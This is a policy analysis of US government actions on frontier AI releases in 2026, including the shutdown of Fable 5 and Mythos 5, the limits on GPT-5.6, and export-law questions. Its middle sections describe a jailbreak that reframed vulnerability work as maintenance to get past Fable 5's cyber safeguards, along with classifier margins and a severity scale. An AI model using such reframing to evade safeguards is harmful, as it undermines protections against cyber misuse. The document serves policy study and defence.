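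*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the White House cleared the model after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. The general release was set for Thursday, July 9, thirteen days after the preview began, which was close to what Altman had hoped for. The delay may still have been useful, because OpenAI had said it would use the preview to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse without getting in the way of ordinary work, and it is reasonable to test that with a small group of known customers.

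Axios described the GPT-5.6 request as the first time the US government had preemptively asked an American AI company to restrict a model's launch. That is correct on a narrow reading. The April objection came earlier, but it concerned a model that about 50 organisations were already using and that Anthropic had decided not to offer to the public. Officials made the GPT-5.6 request before anyone outside the testing process had the model, and the company wanted a general release. The Commerce Department's June 12 action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also came earlier, but it was a binding order.

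The request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic from the Commerce Department. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that companies were confused about which agency was directing policy. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that the government should be able to recall dangerous AI models, but he called the way it had acted against Anthropic "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

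Officials continued to describe their role as advisory. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes a White House official as saying in July that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That may be legally accurate, but it fits poorly with a launch that had waited for White House clearance. The same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

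### Keeping new models from British testers

AISI has no legal right to see a model before release, so it depends on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. These had worked well enough by August that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had early access to almost every frontier model, according to Sandle of Reuters. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

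On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute in this way. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to others, including international partners, "as quickly as possible". AISI did test OpenAI's Astra that same week (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

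On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. On September 22, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to those models. If that is correct, officials were asking the companies to keep a friendly government's testers away from models they were already launching.

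The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official also told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". It makes some sense for a government to use a new model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before anyone else can look for them. This is a weaker reason to exclude AISI, because AISI is an allied country's testing body and its results help everyone judge the danger. The claim about policy is also hard to check. AISI tested Astra before its public release in early September, so either US agencies had already finished with Astra or they did not apply the policy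 to every model.

It isn't settled whether the request also explains the treatment of Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict access, which would mean officials made it weeks before Politico heard of it. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Butcher also calls the request an order, but the other accounts say officials asked.

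Britain's Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and that no country could tackle these risks alone. Officials privately feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist in step with the administration, the Financial Times reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collects several franker reactions from people outside government, all made before the request became public. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

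Newton-Rex has a point, but if Britain made testing compulsory, an American company could choose not to sell there, and Washington could still object. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected this to continue. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so might see foreign institutes with early access as trying to govern American technology.

McBride's prediction did not hold for long. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself after private lobbying by Narayan, and that American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer stance on international safety work. The reversal had a practical effect, as AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before the model's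 launch. Britain doesn't seem to have agreed to keep quiet about regulation in return. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to give a speech warning that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

### How the requests compare

| | Mythos Preview (April) | GPT-5.6 (June) | British testing (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | No expansion from about 50 to 120 organisations | Launch to about 20 approved companies | No sharing with AISI before US review |
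| Reason given | Misuse, and the government's need for computing power | Hacking ability similar to Mythos | Securing US systems first |
| Notice | Before the expansion took effect | Shortly before launch, after a month of previews | Unclear, possibly before September 1 |
| Duration | Nearly five weeks from press report to expansion | 13 days from preview to general release | 17 days from press report to reversal, and up to six weeks for Mythos 5.1 |
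| Public evidence at the time | Tests of Mythos Preview by Anthropic and AISI | OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 | None offered for the request |

The public evidence in the table came from the developers and AISI. US officials released no test results with any of the requests, so outsiders could check whether a model was powerful but not whether the restriction made sense. The case for caution was clearest for Mythos Preview, since AISI had just shown that it could take over a simulated network. But that evidence concerned the model's abilities, not whether 120 organisations could keep it safe when 50 could.

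The officials' reasons also had less to do with public safety as the year went on. Preventing a stranger from misusing GPT-5.6 would protect people everywhere, while reviewing a model before an ally does mainly protects the country that goes first and may leave the world with less evidence about the model. The September request was the only one that restricted testing instead of use, so the three should not all be counted as requests for more caution.

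### Why the companies agreed

OpenAI publicly justified the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and Altman told staff much the same thing. The stated aim was to get the model released more widely, and OpenAI did not concede that an immediate general release would have been dangerous. It did say that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and it gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. OpenAI might therefore have begun with a limited group even without the government's involvement, which added approval of individual customers.

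Anthropic has said less. In April it talked about advancing "shared priorities" with the government, including cybersecurity and America's lead in AI. In September it said it was coordinating with the government on access, but did not explain why AISI had to wait.

Many observers think OpenAI had little choice. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department's order had led Anthropic to take its best models offline for every customer, and some of Anthropic's own staff still could not use them when OpenAI launched. WIRED's reporters wrote that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary" under those conditions. Lutnick, who spoke to Altman two days before the launch, runs the department that issued the order, and he would not have needed to mention it to put pressure on OpenAI. Nobody has reported that he made a threat, and whether an unspoken threat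 would be unlawful is a separate question.

Other evidence suggests that the order was not the main cause. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic pulled its models, and that officials were responding to the model's abilities rather than becoming stricter in general. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI had chosen to cooperate before June 12 but had not expected terms as strict as the ones it later accepted. The order probably affected those terms more than the decision to cooperate. It showed OpenAI that refusing could lead to a shutdown of unknown length, which would be much worse than a couple of weeks with only 20 customers.

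The order came six weeks later, so it cannot explain Anthropic's behaviour in April. Anthropic had other reasons to avoid a fight then. It was in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary, and both sides called the meeting productive. The White House was also drafting an action that would let agencies use Anthropic's models again. And Anthropic disagreed with the government less than it appeared to, because it also thought Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. In June it wrote that it had not built safeguards strong enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

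By September Anthropic knew what an order could do to its business, and withholding a model from AISI would have lost it few sales, if any. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions another source of pressure, a June 5 national security directive that required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company in that position might well save its objections for something that mattered more to its customers. This is an inference from Anthropic's incentives, though, and the company may have had its own security reasons for keeping Mythos 5.1 inside the United States at first.

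## Why did the United States force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and was the risk real?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for cyber defence. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went to the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using either version, and Anthropic turned both off for all its customers. OpenAI had this order as a precedent two weeks later, when it agreed to launch GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

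Officials believed that a jailbreak had made Mythos-level hacking available to the public. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine work that weaker models already did. On the public evidence, Anthropic was mostly right about the jailbreak, but officials had better reasons to worry about the model than many of their critics admitted.

### From launch to relaunch

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post account that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Those figures roughly match the expansion Anthropic announced on June 2, so perhaps a third of the organisations in that expansion were not on the approved list.

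One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Press accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. Anthropic cut the company off after officials asked, but the episode had already damaged the officials' trust in Anthropic.

Officials knew that Fable 5 was coming. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the June 9 launch and that nobody objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two days later Anthropic made the stronger claim that it had received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials had not yet built the voluntary review process promised in the June 2 executive order, so there may have been no formal step for giving or refusing approval.

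Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 that week and found a way past some of its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had been leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

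The government may have prompted Amazon's warning. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency said Fable 5's guardrails could indeed be stripped away, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

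On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both versions down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. President Trump signed off on the restrictions, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

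The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent his letter at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic now needed a licence before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national inside the United States, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Access by a foreign national inside the country counts as a "deemed export", so the rule covered many of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lawyers dispute whether export law applies to a model that people use over the internet.

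Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut out everyone. Officials had demanded a complete withdrawal that afternoon, so the shutdown can't have been an unwelcome surprise to them, but it was to some allies. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, and politicians in France took the shutdown as proof that Europe needed its own AI.

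Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday. After talks at the Commerce Department on Monday, the two sides had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16, Herrera and Nolan report. The models then came back in stages:

- **June 26:** Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies.
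- **June 27:** Several agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).
- **June 30:** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returned worldwide. Mythos 5 was still available only to US organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating access for its other partners.

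### The officials' case

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its AI "czar", set out the administration's argument on June 13, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that Anthropic itself had said Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and that Fable 5 was the same model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. A partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had got past the safeguards within days, which Sacks considered clearly serious. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order.

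Other facts strengthen this case. The NSA, which employs some of the world's best hackers, agreed that the guardrails could be removed. Anthropic had said at launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An unnecessary pause would also do less harm than wrongly leaving the three-day-old product running. Customers would lose some days of use, whereas attackers might find zero-days that they would still know about after a later withdrawal. On Friday afternoon, officials had known about the technique for only a day and could not know how far it reached. It was reasonable to ask for some kind of short pause.

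It is less clear that Anthropic refused to fix anything. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was to do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Both could be describing the same calls, since an official will hear a company's insistence that there is nothing to fix as a refusal to fix it. However, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

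The demand may also have been impossible to meet. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. If they only wanted Anthropic to block Amazon's technique, that was feasible, but not in 90 minutes.

The jailbreak also can't explain the whole order, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass and only selected partners could use it. A rule based on nationality would be an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same trick. Lutnick's letter instead cited his fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

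*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. The source did not know which group or how it got in, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Good evidence of such access would justify restricting Mythos 5 far better than anything in Amazon's report, but officials have not released any.

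Some critics suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use. Sacks denied it. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours stricter AI rules, as saying the administration made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". The request to OpenAI later in June suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. Still, they negotiated with OpenAI rather than issuing an order as they had with Anthropic, and the bad feeling between Anthropic and the White House may well account for some of that difference.

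### What Amazon's researchers had found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic gave her. She created the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and an older Claude Opus model to review open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

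Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the result slightly differently, reporting that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The two descriptions are fairly easy to reconcile. Programmers often confirm that a patch works by running code that triggers the flaw and checking that nothing happens, and an intelligence official would see a defender's test script as the beginnings of an exploit.

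Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all found the vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. This is strong evidence that what the researchers got out of Fable 5 would have given an attacker nothing that other tools could not provide, some of them without any bypass.

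But the comparison can't show how much more the technique might have unlocked, because the researchers used known and planted flaws that were easy enough for both weak and strong models to find. The important question was whether the same approach, aimed at well-defended software, would have let a stranger use abilities that only Mythos 5 had. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. The NSA seems to have told the White House that the technique would expose them, but press accounts give only the agency's conclusion, not the test behind it or how much effort it would take.

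Anthropic's first account also made the finding sound less serious than its second did. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention exploit code. At that point, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, though the company had reviewed what it believed to be the report. The second account, which followed two weeks of work with officials and Amazon, included the exploit demonstration and called the behaviour "a borderline case" for the safeguards. The change doesn't undermine Anthropic's main argument, but it suggests the company was too quick to dismiss the finding on June 12.

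Anthropic also stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, although testers from the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. That is reassuring, but *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, says that Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 reports a jailbreak by AISI. It worked on single exchanges within hours, and within days AISI had extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

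The same institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, after six hours, but no export order followed. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded the level that Mythos had set. This argument has some merit, because a jailbreak of a more capable model is potentially worse. AISI's spring tests had put GPT-5.5 about level with the April version of Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 was stronger than either. But this jailbreak was worse only if it reached the capabilities that distinguished Mythos 5, and Amazon's examples did not reach them.

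### Security researchers against the order

Moussouris argued that Amazon had found no real bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she thought no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. Meanwhile, attackers would keep using foreign and openly published models, which she expected to catch up within months.

In an open letter published on June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the controls. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including the chief executive of the security company Sophos, a co-founder of Veracode and a former chief of responsible AI at the NSA. They asked for rules based on scientific evidence, made democratically and enforced fairly, with restrictions no broader than safety required.

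The letter had many experienced signatories, which is good evidence that the order made defenders' work harder. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris wrote at the time that her colleagues had not yet read the report. The signatories also argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If the signatories were right, Anthropic had less reason to restrict Mythos 5.

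Davi Ottenheimer, a security professional who also opposed the order, criticised signatories of the letter who had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and now played it down. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's claims contradicted one another and that most defenders couldn't get access to Mythos anyway.

A better argument against the order holds no matter how capable the model is. AI Village, a group that organises public attacks on AI systems at the hacker conference DEF CON, agrees with Lutnick in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that determined attackers can get past guardrails. But it points out that this is true of every large language model, so a government that demanded perfect resistance could not apply the standard consistently. Anthropic similarly warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop new releases by every frontier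 developer.

This argument works against a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall, but not against a stricter standard for stronger models, which seems closer to what officials wanted. To apply such a standard, they would have needed a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones, and in June there was no agreed method.

In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) interviewed Chris McGuire, who had worked on AI policy at the State Department and the White House. McGuire thought the government's concern about powerful models was legitimate and that a company should cooperate in fixing even minor problems. But he did not know whether this problem had to be fixed within half a day or left time to talk, and he said the difference mattered. Officials acted as though they knew the answer, but they have never shown the public how they knew.

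### The safety margin

Much of the disagreement comes from how strictly Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers. In a document released soon after the relaunch, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk requests include writing exploits and breaking into systems, which authorized professional testers and criminals both do. Low-risk requests include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Benign requests include debugging and installing patches.

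Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk groups. They also deliberately block many low-risk requests and catch some benign ones. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin. A classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between what it allows and what it blocks, so if Anthropic sets that boundary well within the range of harmless requests, a request that is wrongly allowed will usually be harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and security workers joked on launch day about how little the model would do for them.

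A jailbreak can therefore defeat a safeguard without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get only into the margin, from narrow ones, which unlock something harmful, and universal ones. It classes Amazon's finding as minor. This explains how Amazon could truthfully report that it had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic could truthfully reply that they had worked.

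Anthropic's classification makes an exception for finding flaws that other models can also find, which covers the vulnerabilities here. The exploit demonstration is harder to excuse, because the classification puts exploit development in the high-risk group with no such exception, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. An official who read the classification could fairly say that Fable 5 had done one thing its safeguards were meant to prevent, even if the result was of little use to anyone.

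To get the models back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that was among those that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, it can do the same work. The classifier makes sense as a way to keep people from probing Fable 5, but it does little to keep those particular flaws from an attacker.

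The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a quite different approach.

The new classifier makes defenders' work harder. Anthropic acknowledges that it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that such tasks are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, which would spare them the problem. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests it now blocks, so it's hard to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

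CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and a safeguard can be extraordinarily strong compared with others and still fail against the NSA. But if CAISI thought that highly of the original safeguards, Lutnick shut down the model either before hearing from his department's testers or despite their view.

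### How serious was the jailbreak?

Because there was no common standard, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to propose one. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria, and the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise.

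The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding. The entries are inferences from what each side has argued.

| Criterion | Likely score on Anthropic's account | Where officials might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, because weaker models did the same work | High, if the technique also works on targets that defeat weaker models |
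| Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on | Low, because it unlocked one kind of behaviour | Medium, because it exposed several flaws and a user could try it on any code |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Low, because people had to do several steps by hand | Medium, because the requests themselves were ordinary |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique | Low at first, because Amazon reported it privately | High, because Amazon found it within days of launch and public accounts soon gave the gist |

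Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. On Anthropic's evidence, officials following the scale on June 12 would have noted the finding and carried on. If the NSA had shown that the technique gave access to Mythos-level abilities, the score would have been high on capability gain and at least moderate on the rest. Even if both sides had accepted the framework, they could still have disagreed about the capability gain.

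An assessor may also raise the level if a jailbreak exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to protect. Moussouris defended Anthropic by claiming that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but under this rule that claim would have counted against the company. Anthropic's new classifier weakens that argument, but it has some drawbacks for ordinary users.

The draft measures capability gain against the tools that exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have helped attackers greatly. Today it would score zero because ordinary scanners detect the flaw, as IT Brief New Zealand explains. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but the same jailbreak's severity rating falls as rival models improve. The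 whole industry could therefore grow more dangerous while each developer correctly points out that its competitors' models do the same.

CNAS proposed a similar test on June 26. It would be based on how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it works only in single exchanges or through long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the unlocked abilities are, and how many people could reproduce it. The main difference from Anthropic's draft is that CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. That would have produced the evidence missing in June. Anthropic's draft gives developers a way to rank reports and explain them to officials, but has no rule for whose score prevails when developers and officials disagree.

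Anthropic's published draft added scoring rules and worked examples to the four headings it had announced on June 30. The company called the draft an early version and asked researchers, industry and governments for criticism. It also opened a programme for outsiders to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start adding preliminary protections against jailbreaks in the most severe class as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

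### What Anthropic promised

On June 30 Anthropic published a set of commitments to the US government, some new and some building on nearly two years of joint testing:

- **Early access.** For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, chosen agencies will get both the model and its safeguards before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside the government's testers.
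- **Information.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials and share new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will see its threat reports before publication. It will also join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities created under the June 2 order.
- **Research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government tests.
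- **Common standards.** Anthropic will help officials and other developers write a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Giving testers the safeguards as well as the model would address the main failure in June. An agency that has spent weeks attacking a model's classifiers is less likely to learn of a weakness from a phone call two days after launch, and would find it harder to claim afterwards that the weakness surprised it. But Anthropic did not promise to delay a release if the testers objected, and did not say how long they would have to test.

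Lutnick described the agreement in firmer terms in a letter seen by Reuters. He wrote that he was lifting the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

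Anthropic had said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The settlement gave officials much of that power over one company without that process. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the reversal but saw in the affair "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic was then preparing to go public, knowing that Lutnick could cut off its best products again with another letter.

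## Does the law allow a government to stop a release?

No US statute gives officials a general power to block an AI model. When the Commerce Department issued an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it relied on export law, which Congress wrote mainly to stop goods and know-how from leaving the country. The department can very likely use that law to stop Anthropic from sending a model's weights abroad. But it probably can't use it to stop a Canadian from typing questions to a model that runs in the United States, at least under the interpretation Commerce had followed since 2009. No court has ruled on this, because Commerce lifted the order first.

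### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its power to control exports, and the Export Administration Regulations contain the detailed rules. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. The bureau can require a licence only if the regulations cover the item, the item is being exported, and there is a reason to control it.

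An item can be a physical good, software or "technology". According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of something else. Blueprints for a jet engine would qualify.

A company can export technology without sending it out of the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the deemed export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a work visa does, however long she has worked at the company.

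The bureau controls many items through a public list. It also uses is-informed letters, like the one to Anthropic, to require a licence for exports that the public rules would otherwise allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The letters usually concern particular customers and often come before a public rule.

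The letters are fast because they skip most of the usual steps, including a public comment period. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House hearing in July that they also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. But a letter can only add a licence requirement to something that already counts as an export.

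### The legal grounds for the June 12 letter

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before giving foreign nationals access, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a power over emerging technologies in section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act and a rule about foreign military intelligence in section 744.22(b) of the regulations.

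The emerging-technology power lets Commerce act by letter. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that they need a licence. However, the power covers only technology that the government has identified through a process involving several departments. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and how controls would affect its development in the United States, and they must give the public a chance to comment.

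Commerce doesn't appear to have done this for frontier models. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about it on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later told the House that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He may well be right that is-informed letters don't generally need one. But Congress made the interagency process part of section 4817, so a letter that relies on that section does need it.

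Commerce could reply that it asked for public comment in November 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI and machine learning. That seems a stretch, because Commerce was asking which technologies the government should identify, and nobody commenting then could have had a model like Fable 5 in mind. Neither side has much precedent to rely on, since an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

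The same section, 4817, also bars Commerce from controlling "informational materials", by cross-reference to an exemption that Congress wrote into sanctions law to protect things like books and films. Harvard Law Review describes this exemption as a limit on sanctions that the export regulations lack, which is true of the regulations in general but not of controls under section 4817. If Fable 5's answers are informational materials, the emerging-technology ground has a second problem. A court might reject that classification, because a system that writes and runs code on request is not much like a book.

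The military-intelligence rule requires no such process. Commerce only has to find an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and a few countries under heavier restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. The bureau reviews licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic's right to apply for one was of little use.

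The rule defines a military-intelligence "end use" narrowly, as work on items from certain lists of military equipment. But it also covers any military-intelligence "end user", such as Russia's GRU, anywhere in the world, so it would cover a GRU officer who signs up for Fable 5 from Portugal. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Kessler told the House that the order rested on the department's own evaluation and that CAISI does such assessments, but Commerce has not published one.

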